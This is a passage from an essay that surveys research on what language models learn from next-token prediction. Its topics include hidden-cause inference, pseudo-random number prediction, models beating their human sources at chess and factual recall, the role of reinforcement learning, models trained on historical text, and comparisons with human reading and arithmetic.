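- *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) added a task in which the network learns the order of the tokens to come. In the hardest setup, with five paths of length five, this was the only method that achieved perfect accuracy.
- *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) reports that training networks to predict several tokens at once also solves the original task. It adds a variant of the task, based on a branching tree, in which the shortcut doesn't work. On that variant, ordinary next-token training began to learn planning but remained weaker.
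- Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking into the Future*, let a network run several extra steps of internal calculation before some tokens and trained those steps to predict the tokens ahead. It did much better than ordinary training on mazes and Sudoku.

All of these networks learn from existing answers, so the data already contained the information they needed. Whether a model finds a hidden cause therefore depends partly on how training presents the text, which gives the critics' view some support.

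*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025) reports a result that points the other way. It used the same kind of graph but didn't include it in the prompt. Instead, the network memorised one very large graph during training, from many separate examples that each gave a single connection. The network was also trained to find complete paths to some of the endpoints, and it could then find paths to other endpoints, even on huge graphs.

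The network had seen each connection on these paths, but never a complete path to any of the endpoints in the test, so it can't have just recalled the answers. Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that it had arranged the points internally a little like places on a map, which reflected distances even between points that had never appeared together. This made finding a path much easier than chaining together separate facts. Why the network arranges points this way is unclear, as the paper's title states, and the evidence comes only from artificial graphs. If the same thing happens with text, a model could learn connections between facts from different documents that no single writer had put together.

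### Pseudo-random numbers

Programs often need numbers that look random, and many get them from a simple formula. A linear congruential generator multiplies its current number by a, adds c, and keeps the remainder after dividing by m. If a = 5, c = 3 and m = 16, a sequence that starts at 0 continues 3, 2, 13, 4, 7, 6, 1, 8. These numbers alternate between even and odd, and a predictor that has learned only this saves one bit on each number. Other patterns repeat every 4 or 8 numbers, so the predictor can keep improving without finding the formula.

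Tao and Barkeshli (2025), in *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, studied a harder type, permuted congruential generators, which use the same formula but scramble the result and output only part of it. Their networks had up to about 50 million parameters and learned to predict sequences with values of a and c that had not appeared in training, so they were inferring something about each new sequence rather than reproducing a memorised one. The best published attacks on these generators require knowing a and m in advance. In a simpler test with m = 65,536 and single-bit outputs, a network predicted the 256th bit with 95% accuracy.

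The accuracy rose in jumps after the network had seen 2 numbers, then 4, then 8, and so on, which suggests that the scrambling leaves some of the repeating patterns for the network to use. The network needed to see about ½√m numbers to reach 90% accuracy, which is 128 for m = 65,536 and 1,024 for the largest m in the study, about 4 million. The predictions also took far less computing than a brute-force search would have.

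Training became much harder as m grew. Once m reached about a million, networks trained directly on the task failed to learn it in the training time Tao and Barkeshli allowed. Training succeeded only when it started from a network that had learned a smaller m and included some of the easier sequences at first. Ordinary training text also contains many easy problems alongside hard ones, but nobody arranges them to prepare a network for a particular generator.

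The default generator in NumPy, a popular software package, is of the same type, with m = 2¹²⁸. If the square-root rule still held at that size, a network would need about 9 × 10¹⁸ numbers before it could predict the next one reliably. At a billion numbers a second, that would take nearly 300 years. *Transformers in Pseudo-Random Number Generation* (2025) proves that a transformer can carry out the calculations of a linear congruential generator and of the Mersenne Twister, another common type, so the size of a network isn't necessarily the obstacle. But the proof constructs the parameters directly and doesn't show that training would find them.

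None of these generators is meant to be secure. We can predict, without running the experiment, that a network would fail to learn to predict the output of a cryptographic generator. The generator's program is public, so anyone can produce as much training data as they like and attack the generator by training a network on it. If a network learned to predict the output after a feasible amount of training, that would show the generator had never been secure. The same reasoning applies to Yudkowsky's list of hashes, as long as the passwords are long enough to rule out trying them all.

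### Writers and players

In ordinary text, the person writing is one of the most useful hidden causes to infer. Shai and colleagues suggested treating each user as a separate process. A predictor would then have to infer both who is writing and what state that person is in, and its loss should fall over the course of a document as it gets more evidence. They thought their theory could predict how quickly the loss falls, but their experiments didn't include human writers.

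In a simpler, invented example, half the players on a chess website are beginners, who blunder on 8% of their moves, and half are experts, who blunder on 2%. At the start of a game, a predictor should expect a player to blunder on 5% of moves. If the first move is a blunder, the probability that the player is a beginner rises from 50% to 80%, and the expected rate rises to 6.8%. If the first ten moves are sound instead, the probability falls to about 35% and the expected rate to 4.1%. A rough estimate of the player's skill therefore improves the predictions, even if the record doesn't include the player's rating.

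Each move or sentence can add a little to an estimate of the person behind it, and updating that estimate takes little calculation. Jerpelea's hidden directions had both properties, and his network learned to follow them, so we should expect models to learn a good deal about the people behind a text. But good human readers do this too. A chess coach can estimate a player's strength from a few games, and people often guess a writer's age or profession correctly.

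It is also hard to separate inference from recall when testing a model on human records. A model may identify the author of a famous speech or continue a famous chess game from memory. The experiments with artificial data avoid this problem by using new processes, new values of a and c, or new endpoints. A similar test on human text would need texts written after the model's training, by authors whose details appear nowhere in the training data. Human readers would also need to make the same guesses from the same texts, so that we could check whether the model had inferred more than an attentive person could.

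### Which causes training finds

Training seems to find a hidden cause when a partial understanding of it already improves the predictions and the model has enough compute for the calculation. The missing rows of the symbol table meet both conditions. Path-finding, at least in its original form, meets only the second. Recovering the missing cells of Rule 30 eventually takes too much compute as their number grows. Hashes with long passwords meet neither condition.

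Neither condition concerns what the writer knew. The networks learned to infer Jerpelea's directions and the missing table rows, though neither appeared in the text they read. This supports Yudkowsky on ordinary hidden causes and Kulveit on cryptographic ones.

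## Whether models outperform the people they learned from

A model can beat people at predicting text, which is what pretraining rewards, or at the activities the text records, such as playing chess and proving theorems. Models were still poor writers when they surpassed people at prediction. It is harder to establish whether pretraining also makes them better at the recorded activities than the people they learned from.

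### Guessing the next token

Shlegeris and colleagues compared people with models using an online game. Players typed the token they thought most likely to come next in a random passage of web text, saw the correct one, and moved on to the next token. Sixty people, who were either connected to the researchers' lab or members of a Facebook group, made 18,530 guesses and were right 29% of the time. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time. GPT-Neo-125M, which is over a thousand times smaller than GPT-3, also scored higher than every player.

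Practice made little difference. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and scored between 26% and 32%.

Part of the gap may exist because the players hadn't studied how GPT-2's software splits words into tokens. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, which made up 62% of the text, the gap shrank considerably. This could be because word fragments confused people, but the filter also removed many rare names, which models predict better than most people do.

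Picking the likeliest token isn't quite what training rewards, so a second game estimated people's perplexity. Nobody can write down 50,000 probabilities for every word, but people can say how much likelier one token is than another. If h(x) is the probability a person gives to token x, and y is the token that really came next, then

h(y) = 1 / Σₓ [h(x) / h(y)]

In the kettle example, a person with the right probabilities thinks coffee and cocoa are each half as likely as tea. The ratios are 1, 1/2 and 1/2, which add up to 2, so the person's probability for tea is 1/2. To avoid asking about every token, Shlegeris and colleagues used GPT-2-small, a model with 117 million parameters, to propose about ten alternatives for each passage. They weighted the answers to correct for the model proposing some tokens more often than others. Players saw the real token beside one alternative and rated the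 probability that the first token was the real one, using 11 options from 1% to 99%.

The 54 players' estimated perplexity was well above GPT-2-small's. This result is less reliable than the first, because it rests on only 120 passages and some players found the scoring confusing. The method also penalizes poor calibration. Someone who often says 99% and is right 80% of the time gets a high loss, even if they have a good sense of which word is coming. Still, language models did better than people in both games, and also in a separate comparison that Shlegeris and colleagues cite. Goldstein and colleagues (2022) found that 50 people together predicted 28% of the words in a podcast transcript, while GPT-2 predicted 36%.

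Newer studies with human participants have mostly asked how closely models' predictions resemble people's, rather than which predicts better. Many use the cloze task, in which people read the start of a sentence and supply the next word. *Large-scale cloze evaluation* (2024) found that most models underestimated the probability of the words people chose, often by several orders of magnitude. A model could do that and still predict real text well, since the words people guess aren't always the ones writers use. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) assumes that models are the better predictors and treats this as a problem for psychologists who want to use them to model human readers.

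GPT-2 predicted text better than the players did, although they, like most adults, could write more coherently. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a predictor also gains from knowing many facts and from tracking differences that no reader would care about. The experiment confirms Yudkowsky's argument that predicting and imitating are separate skills. It also shows that a model can beat people at prediction without being better than them at much else.

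### Chess and the majority vote

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) examines when a model trained on people's choices can make better choices than any of those people. The paper calls this outcome transcendence and proves that one simple kind of model can't achieve it.

Suppose several chess players of different strengths each choose moves in the same positions, and a model learns to predict a move without knowing who made it. If the players are equally represented, a perfect predictor gives each move the average of the players' probabilities. When the model plays by sampling from those probabilities, its average score is

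model's score = (1/k) Σᵢ (player i's score) ≤ best player's score

where k is the number of players. An average can't exceed its largest member, so the model can't beat the best player. This is Proposition 1, and it holds even with unlimited data and an unlimited network. It looks like a proof of the human ceiling, but it depends on two assumptions: that every player is equally likely to have supplied any given move, and that the model samples at a temperature of 1.

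Lowering the temperature removes the second assumption. Suppose that in some position 60% of players find the right move and the others split evenly among four wrong ones. At a temperature of 1, the model plays the right move 60% of the time. At 0.5, the program squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. The squares are 0.36 for the right move and 0.01 for each wrong one, so the model plays the right move 0.36/0.40, or 90%, of the time. As the temperature approaches zero, that share approaches 100%, because the model increasingly favors the move most players chose.

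The vote can also favor a mistake. If 60% of players fall into the same trap and 40% find the right move, a temperature of 0.5 lowers the chance of the right move from 40% to 31%, and near zero the model always falls into the trap. Low temperature removes scattered mistakes but reinforces shared ones. A model trained on the child who slips on one sum in 50 would get every sum right, but a model trained on a class that always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger would make that error every time.

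A model can pick the right answer whenever that answer has more support than any other, even without a majority. Proposition 4 of *Transcendence* covers specialists who are perfect in their own area and guess at random elsewhere. With ten specialists and ten possible answers per question, one specialist knows the answer and the other nine guess, so the right answer gets a probability of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, while each wrong answer gets 0.09. Each specialist is right 19% of the time overall, but a model that always picks the most likely answer is right every time.

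To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained networks with 50 million parameters on Lichess games played only by people rated below a certain level. The networks received the moves as text, without the board or the rules. At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached ratings of around 1500 (about 1450 for the first, according to one passage in the paper). By the usual rating formula, a player rated 1500 should score about 95% against one rated 1000. The advantage disappeared at higher temperatures, as predicted.

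Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the network's estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. Weak players often play reasonably until one serious blunder, and if they blunder in different places, a vote among their moves avoids most of the blunders.

The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues think this is because stronger players choose less varied moves, which leaves fewer scattered mistakes to remove, and they measured lower variety in the common positions of that dataset. They describe a player rated 1000 as a noisy version of one rated 1500, but say this doesn't hold between 1500 and 2000. The other two networks also stopped at about 1500, so another, simpler explanation may be that a network of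 this size can't play better than that without being given the board position.

This is clear evidence that a model trained only to predict can beat everyone it learned from, though it is weak evidence that such a model can find anything new. Many weak players had already made the network's best moves, and Zhang and colleagues say their results don't show that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

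### Three ways to beat the sources

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, distinguished three ways a model can outperform its sources: denoising, selection and generalization. They kept the structure of a collection of real facts but replaced the people and places with invented ones, so that no model could have already learned the answers. They then created artificial experts, gave each one some of the facts, and had it write short paragraphs about them.

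In denoising, a model in effect takes a majority vote of the experts it learned from. Each expert in the experiment knew 20% of the facts and held false beliefs about the rest, with errors scattered at random. A version of GPT-2 trained on paragraphs from 100 of these experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly, but it stayed close to the experts' 20% when sampled at a temperature of 1.

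Selection drops the other assumption behind Proposition 1, that every expert is equally likely to write about everything. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer each answer 90% of questions in their own field correctly and 30% in the other's, so both score 60% on an even mix of questions. If both write equally often about both fields, a perfect predictor at a temperature of 1 also scores 60%. But if the lawyer writes 80% of the text about law and the cryptographer writes 80% of the text about cryptography, the predictor scores 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%, still at a temperature of 1.

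Abreu and colleagues proved that selection requires experts to write more about the subjects on which they are more reliable. In their experiments, the model was almost perfectly accurate even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts, provided there were enough experts and they mostly wrote about what they knew. Selection works better than voting when non-experts share a misconception, because a vote would repeat it. Selection seems likely to matter a great deal for real text, since lawyers write most of what people publish about law, but it would fail on subjects that attract confident amateurs.

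Generalization concerns answers that no expert knows. One expert might know that Anna works for Borealis, and another that Borealis is based in Lund. Neither can name the city where Anna's employer is based, but someone who has read both can. Abreu and colleagues trained a larger, one-billion-parameter model on single facts and on 80,000 examples of two-step facts in which one expert knew both steps. They then tested it on questions that required facts from two different experts. The model answered 34% correctly, compared with 20% for simple shortcuts based on which names tend to appear together. It recalled the separate facts almost perfectly, so the difficulty was in combining them.

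Varying the wording of the single facts raised the score to 37%, and letting the model write out the intermediate step raised it to over 60%. Abreu and colleagues point out that writing out the step turns generalization back into selection. Once the model has written "Borealis", the remaining question is where Borealis is based, and some expert has already answered that. A worked multiplication has the same advantage over a bare result.

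Denoising and selection pool what people already know. They fit Kulveit's description of GPT-4 as "width superhuman", because a well-organised committee of the writers could in principle give the same answers. Generalization goes further, because the answer appears nowhere in the text. The text does contain the two facts needed to work it out, though, and a person shown both would put them together at once.

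None of the three covers the new disease example, where a model works out a pattern that no doctor noticed. Abreu and colleagues say their framework leaves out what they call skill discovery. The best evidence for discovery still comes from networks trained on artificial data, such as the one that learned to estimate the missing rows of a table.

### Pretraining or reinforcement learning

By 2026, AI systems were proving mathematical results that no person had proved. The mathematician Paul Erdős had asked decades earlier how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Most mathematicians believed that arrangements based on a square grid were essentially the best possible. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had found an infinite family of better arrangements, and outside mathematicians checked the proof. In August OpenAI's *Ten advances in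 mathematics and theoretical computer science* reported progress on ten more open problems, and further manuscripts followed in October.

These results don't prove that predicting human text leads to superhuman ability, because the models had also been through reinforcement learning. That kind of training doesn't need human examples to imitate, as AlphaGo Zero showed. OpenAI described the model behind the May result as a general-purpose reasoning model, not one trained specifically for mathematics, but that doesn't show what it learned in pretraining and what it learned afterwards.

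OpenAI's staff give reinforcement learning much of the credit for their models' performance. When OpenAI announced its o3 model, it said it had increased the computing power for reinforcement learning tenfold and that performance was still improving. In 2025 an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. Its developers told Scientific American about the role of rewards and of letting the model think for hours, far longer than the few minutes a person had needed for earlier problems. Outsiders couldn't check how much each factor contributed, and The Decoder reported criticism that OpenAI had not disclosed the model's design, training data or costs.

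Researchers have been able to look more closely at smaller, public models. A common method is to give a model k attempts at each problem and count the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds, a measure called pass@k. Suppose a base model solves a certain problem 2% of the time. It will usually fail if it gets one attempt, but with 256 attempts its chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.98²⁵⁶ ≈ 99.4%

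If reinforcement learning raises the success rate on a single attempt to 60%, the model becomes far more useful, but it could solve the problem before that training.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found this pattern in models trained with rewards for answers that a program can check. Reinforcement learning improved results on a single attempt, but with many attempts the base models solved as many problems as the trained ones, and sometimes more. The base models also gave reasonable probabilities to the reasoning that the trained models wrote, so they could already produce it. By contrast, models trained on a stronger model's written solutions often solved problems that their base models couldn't.

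A weakness of this measure is that when the answer is a small whole number, some of the 256 attempts may reach it by luck or through faulty reasoning. OpenAI's results are proofs, and a long proof is much harder to produce by accident.

A second line of evidence is that base models can perform better without further training. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) raised the probability of each whole answer to a power greater than 1 and rescaled the results. Calculating this exactly isn't feasible, so their program approximates it by redrafting parts of an answer and favoring the more probable version. On a single attempt, base models sampled this way did about as well as models trained with reinforcement learning, and occasionally better.

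This resembles lowering the temperature, but a 2026 paper also called *Reasoning with Sampling* explains that the two are different. Low temperature sharpens the distribution over each next token separately, while Karan and Du's method sharpens the distribution over whole answers. Suppose a solution can start in two ways. The model chooses the first start 60% of the time and then has six equally likely ways to continue, so each complete answer has a probability of 0.1. It chooses the second start 40% of the time and always continues in the same way, giving one answer with a probability of 0.4. A temperature of 0.5 raises the first start to 69%. Squaring the probabilities of the complete answers instead gives the six a total of 0.06 and the single one 0.16, so after rescaling, the second start has a probability of 73%. A start that leads to one clear conclusion may well be better than a more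 common start with many equally likely continuations.

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, questioned whether the sharpened probabilities explain the improvement. They fine-tuned models to match those probabilities much more closely than Karan and Du's sampling does. If the explanation were right, the closer match should have helped more, but the gains were erratic and limited to certain models and tasks. They concluded that the benefit comes simply from finding answers to which the base model already assigns high probability. On this account, the ability still comes from the base model, but the method of extracting it is less dependable.

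Reinforcement learning of this kind has trouble adding new abilities. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains that the model learns from its own successful attempts, so it learns nothing from problems it never solves. The paper argues that a curriculum, in which easier problems prepare the model for harder ones, can overcome this limitation. Networks that learned to predict pseudo-random numbers needed similar help before they could handle the larger generators.

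It is also hard to distinguish strengthening an old ability from adding a new one. In Byrnes's example, a base model gets each step of a 20-step problem right 10% of the time, so it practically never solves the whole problem. If practice on shorter problems raises the success rate for each step to 90%, the model will solve the whole problem 12% of the time. The base model could sometimes do each step, but nobody would ever have seen it solve the whole problem. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning could plausibly produce many changes like this.

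For the public models, pretraining seems to have supplied most of the methods, and reinforcement learning made the models use them reliably. We can't assume the same of the systems that produced the new mathematics, because outsiders can't give an internal OpenAI base model 256 attempts at a problem. Even if those base models already had nearly all the methods, we would still need to know whether the methods came from human proofs or went beyond them.

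### Models trained only on old text

A cleaner test would use a model that has seen no text from after a certain date. If the model made a discovery that people made only after that date, nobody could have told it the answer. If it had also received no reinforcement learning, its ability to make the discovery must have come from prediction.

Ordinary models can't take this test because they have read about the discoveries. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gave a model with 20 billion parameters pairs of scientific explanations and asked which one reinterpreted the existing evidence, as Einstein's relativity did with Hendrik Lorentz's theory of the aether. The model chose correctly 87% of the time when the text named the episode, but 48%, no better than chance, after the researchers disguised the names. It still got relativity right every time, probably because the formula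 is recognisable whatever the symbols are called. The study covered only five episodes, two of them invented. *InquiTree* (2026) found a similar weakness in AI research agents, with all but one of the models doing worse on papers published after their training data ended. Newer papers may be harder for other reasons, but the result adds to the suspicion that models are remembering some of the insights they appear to reach themselves.

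Several groups have trained models from scratch on historical text. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a model of classical Chinese and lists other historical models, including Ranke-4B, GPT-1900 and TimeCapsuleLLM. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 54 billion tokens of pre-1913 text. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, and an identical network trained on modern web text for comparison.

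Levine and colleagues tested whether models trained on pre-1931 text could write programs in Python, a language from the 1990s. They showed the models a few example programs and gave them 100 attempts at each new problem. The models solved some problems and slowly improved with size, but they did far worse than their modern counterparts. All the correct answers were one-line programs or slight changes to an example. In the most interesting case, a model was given a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and was asked for the decoder. It copied the function and changed a plus sign to a minus. This suggests some grasp of how to undo an operation, which it could have learned from arithmetic in its training text. It is a modest case of applying old knowledge to something new, and a person from 1930 with the same examples could surely have done it.

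Another experiment measured the model's loss (its prediction error) on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times*. The loss rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. The model was therefore worse at predicting the future than the past, but the experiment didn't compare it with the writers it learned from. That comparison would require scoring forecasts people published around 1930 against the same events.

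It is also difficult to keep text written after the cutoff date out of the training data. The model had learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany from later text that slipped in, perhaps through modern introductions to old books. Anyone claiming that such a model made a discovery would have to rule out this kind of leak.

Levine and colleagues quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, asking whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The results so far show no sign of this, but they come from small models. *talkie* was trained with about a thirtieth of the computation used for Chinchilla in 2022, measured roughly by multiplying parameters by training tokens. Much of its training text was also full of scanning errors. In a controlled comparison, models trained on raw machine transcriptions of old books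 learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same books. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT, though a cutoff early enough to test general relativity would leave less text.

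## Whether a trained predictor works like a human mind

Yudkowsky ended his essay by saying it would be surprising if GPTs thought the way humans do. People who claim that a model does or doesn't think like a person may be comparing its outputs, its errors, or its internal steps with a person's.

A predictor can give the same answers as a person without using the same methods. To work out 17 × 24, one person might add 340 and 68, while another takes 17 × 25 = 425 and subtracts 17. Both get 408, so the answer doesn't show which method they used. A mistake is better evidence, because someone who answers 425 probably used the second method and forgot the last step. But a predictor can learn to reproduce a person's systematic errors without being prone to them. The errors a model makes when a task calls for the right answer are therefore better evidence of how it works than the errors it predicts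 in somebody else's text.

### Reading times

People tend to spend longer on unexpected words, so their reading times show some of what they predicted. Psychologists measure how unexpected a word is by its surprisal, which is the same as a model's loss on that word. If a model's predictions match those of readers, readers should slow down on the words where its loss is high.

In *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, Oh and Schuler (2022) tested 17 models from three families, ranging from 124 million to 66 billion parameters, on two sets of human reading times. In one, 181 people read ten stories, pressing a key to reveal each word. In the other, a camera tracked the eyes of ten people as they read 67 newspaper editorials. Oh and Schuler first predicted the reading times from simple facts such as word length, then measured how much adding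 a model's surprisal improved the prediction.

In all three families, the smallest model helped most in predicting readers' behavior, and each larger model helped less than the one before, even though the larger models predicted the text better.

The biggest discrepancies between predicted and actual reading times were on nouns and adjectives, especially names. Suppose, with made-up figures, that readers slow down by 4 milliseconds for each bit of surprisal, and that a text says Elvis Presley was born in Tupelo. If "Tupelo" has a surprisal of 8 bits under a small model, the predicted delay is 32 milliseconds. Under a large model that has learned the fact, the surprisal might be 1 bit and the predicted delay 4 milliseconds, which is far too short for readers who don't know where Elvis was born.

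In *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size* (2024), Oh, Yue and Schuler tested this explanation on four families of models and four sets of reading times. They sorted the words into five groups by their frequency in English. The larger models' disadvantage was greatest in the rarest group, mainly because those models predicted rare words too well.

Better prediction can make a model more or less like a human reader. Until about 2022, studies consistently found that better predictors matched readers more closely. Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, reconciled this with evidence that better predictors can match readers less closely by testing models at different points in training. For most models of modern size, the fit improved until they had been trained on about two billion tokens, then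 got worse. That is well over ten times as much language as a child meets by the age of 12, which *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* puts at 100 million words at most.

A difference in knowledge needn't mean a different way of thinking. A person who had memorised an encyclopedia wouldn't slow down at "Tupelo" either, and we wouldn't conclude that they had a different kind of mind. *To model human linguistic prediction* also describes differences in short-term memory, which are better evidence that models and people use different methods. When a passage repeats, a model can give the repeated words probabilities close to 1, but people can't predict them nearly as accurately. Many readers stumble over "The old man the boat", in which "man" is a verb, while models show only mild difficulty. Readers also sometimes accept sentences such as "The keys on the table is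 rusty", an error that models make much less often. Limiting a model's access to earlier words usually makes it match human reading times better.

### A simpler explanation, and an exception

Michaelov and Levy (2026) offer another explanation in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*. They suggest that reading times mostly reflect very simple statistics, such as how often one word follows another. The average reader spends less than 250 milliseconds on a word, but the brain response associated with its meaning comes 300 to 500 milliseconds after the reader first sees it. So the eyes often have to move on before the reader has fully understood the preceding words.

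Michaelov and Levy followed a family of models through training, measuring how closely the models' surprisal matched reading times and how closely it matched counts of word pairs. The two measures rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.99 in one comparison. Models first learn which words are common, then which pairs are common, and later more complicated patterns. Their predictions matched both the word-pair counts and the reading times most closely after about two billion tokens of training.

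If this is right, the reading studies are weaker evidence about minds than they seem. They compare a model's best prediction, made with the whole text available, to what a reader has worked out in a quarter of a second. Michaelov and Levy don't claim that people understand text by counting word pairs.

Results from Chinese add a further complication. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models of five sizes on the same 30 billion tokens of Chinese and tested them on readers of a detective novel, news reports and encyclopedia-style passages. This table gives the improvement in predicting the total time readers spent on each word. Only numbers in the same row are comparable.

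| Text | 14 million parameters | 70 million | 160 million | 410 million | 1.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detective novel | 1,216 | 2,219 | 2,506 | 2,610 | 2,642 |
| News reports | 365 | 488 | 508 | 396 | 396 |
| Encyclopedia-style passages | 100 | 103 | 100 | 68 | 28 |

The fit got worse beyond a certain model size on the news and encyclopedia passages, as in English, but kept improving on the novel. The novel result is unlikely to be a fluke, because the novel has about nine times as many words as the news reports and over 25 times as many as the encyclopedia passages. The type of text probably doesn't fully explain the difference, since Oh, Yue and Schuler's English data included a detective novel by Agatha Christie, on which the larger models did worse. But the largest Chinese model is small by current standards, so the fit on the novel might still decline at larger sizes. For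 now, the finding that better predictors are worse models of readers looks common in English, with exceptions elsewhere.

### Inner layers and brain recordings

All of these studies used the model's final prediction, which a transformer normally computes from its last layer. Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, examined what the models would have predicted at earlier layers. They converted each earlier layer's activations directly into next-word probabilities, skipping the layers after it.

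They did this for 21 models and compared the results with 15 sets of human data. The early and middle layers usually fit human reading times better than the final ones. On the newspaper editorials, layers between a fifth and two fifths of the way through the model improved the prediction about 70% more than the last fifth did. When they compared models using each one's best layer, the larger models usually did as well as the smaller ones or better.

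This comparison somewhat favours large models because they have more layers to choose from. The smallest model in the study had 6 and the largest had 64. But on five sets of reading data, typically about 80% of the inner layers in models with over a billion parameters beat the best final layer in their family, at least with the simpler of two conversion methods. However, in a task where people chose between two possible next words, the larger models did worse on one set of stories, even at their best layers. They also did worse in several languages other than English.

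The early layers' predictions resembled word-pair counts, which fits Michaelov and Levy's explanation. A large model may therefore first make something like the quick, shallow prediction that guides a reader's eyes, and then make a better one. The title's "human-like internally" is a strong description of this. The intermediate probabilities help predict human measurements, but that is still a comparison of outputs, taken from an earlier stage.

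Goldstein and colleagues compared people's guesses about the next word in a podcast with GPT-2's, and also recorded electrical activity in listeners' brains. The signals contained information about the next word before the speaker said it, and afterwards reflected how surprising it was. So people listening to ordinary speech seem to predict upcoming words and respond to errors, as a model does in training. This is good evidence that brains and models share a task, but it doesn't show that they perform it in the same way.

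The effect of model size depends on the measurement. Michaelov and Levy cite work from 2026 in which better language models better accounted for the N400, an electrical response that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears. But *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) reports the opposite for brain scans that measure blood flow. Kuribayashi and colleagues matched slower human responses, including the N400, mostly to later layers, which could explain why the best model differs between measurements.

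### Errors that follow the probability of the answer

Reading studies have no correct answers to score a model against. In *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, on 11 tasks, most of which have exactly one correct answer. They expected the models to do better when the answer was likely text, even though the answer's likelihood doesn't change how the task works.

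One task was to decode messages in which each letter had moved 13 places along the alphabet, so that "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!" GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages correctly when the answer was an ordinary sentence, but 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. When GPT-4 had to reverse a list of words, it was right 97% of the time if the result was a likely sentence and 53% if it wasn't. Several models counted the words in a list more accurately when the total was a multiple of ten, which people write more often than the numbers in between.

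Performance also depended on how common the task was. People online often use a 13-letter shift to hide the answers to puzzles, but rarely use a 12-letter shift. GPT-4 scored at least 50% on the three most common shifts and less than 3% on all the others. Given one message with a ten-letter shift, it responded with "To be or not to be" and continued the speech.

McCoy and colleagues explain these errors with Bayes' theorem. Given a coded message, the probability of a decoded sentence is proportional to

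P(message | sentence) × P(sentence)

Someone who decodes perfectly can ignore how likely a sentence is in ordinary text, because only the right sentence fits the coded letters. A model that is unsure about the code has to weigh both the fit and the likelihood. Suppose it has to choose between "their names were chanted", which is correct, and "their names were changed". The letters favour "chanted" by 20 to 1, but "changed" is 100 times as likely in ordinary text. The combined odds are 5 to 1 in favour of "changed", so the model will probably get it wrong.

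GPT-4 did make this mistake, but the example isn't ideal because "t" and "g" are 13 places apart, so leaving that one letter in code would have produced the same word. However, McCoy and colleagues tested many sentences with one unlikely word, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the more likely sentence more often than the correct one.

Somebody who can shift letters by 13 places can usually shift them by 12, so these don't look like human errors. But McCoy and colleagues didn't test any people, and they say they can't make strong claims about the difference without doing so. People also find likely sentences easier to process, and a proofreader can easily misread "chanted" as "changed". A fair comparison would give people the same messages and have them answer immediately, without writing anything down. GPT-4 was more accurate when it could write out its steps, but it still did better on common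 shifts and likely sentences.

The models also date from 2023 and 2024 and had been through post-training. Their scores are a poor guide to current systems, which routinely write out their reasoning and can run a short program to decode a message. McCoy and colleagues only claimed that some tasks are harder for models than others, and they noted that a version of GPT-4 that could run code did much better. The experiments still show that training on text can affect how a model performs on tasks that have nothing to do with predicting text.

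### How models add

Studies of arithmetic come closest to comparing a trained predictor's internal steps with a person's, because schools teach a standard method. To add 36 and 59, a pupil adds 6 and 9, writes down 5, carries 1, and adds it to 3 and 5.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, adds 36 and 59. One part of the calculation estimated the rough size of the answer. Another used the final digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the answer must end in 5. Together these give 95, the only number ending in 5 that is close to the estimate. When asked how it had reached 95, however, the model described carrying the 1.

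The model probably learned to explain addition and to do it from different examples. People often write out the schoolbook method, so a model can learn to describe it by predicting their explanations. They also write many sums with only the answers, and any method that gives the right number lowers the loss on those. A model's account of its own thinking is therefore weak evidence of how it reached an answer. People's accounts of their thinking can be wrong too, but a pupil who carries the 1 on paper has used the method the page shows.

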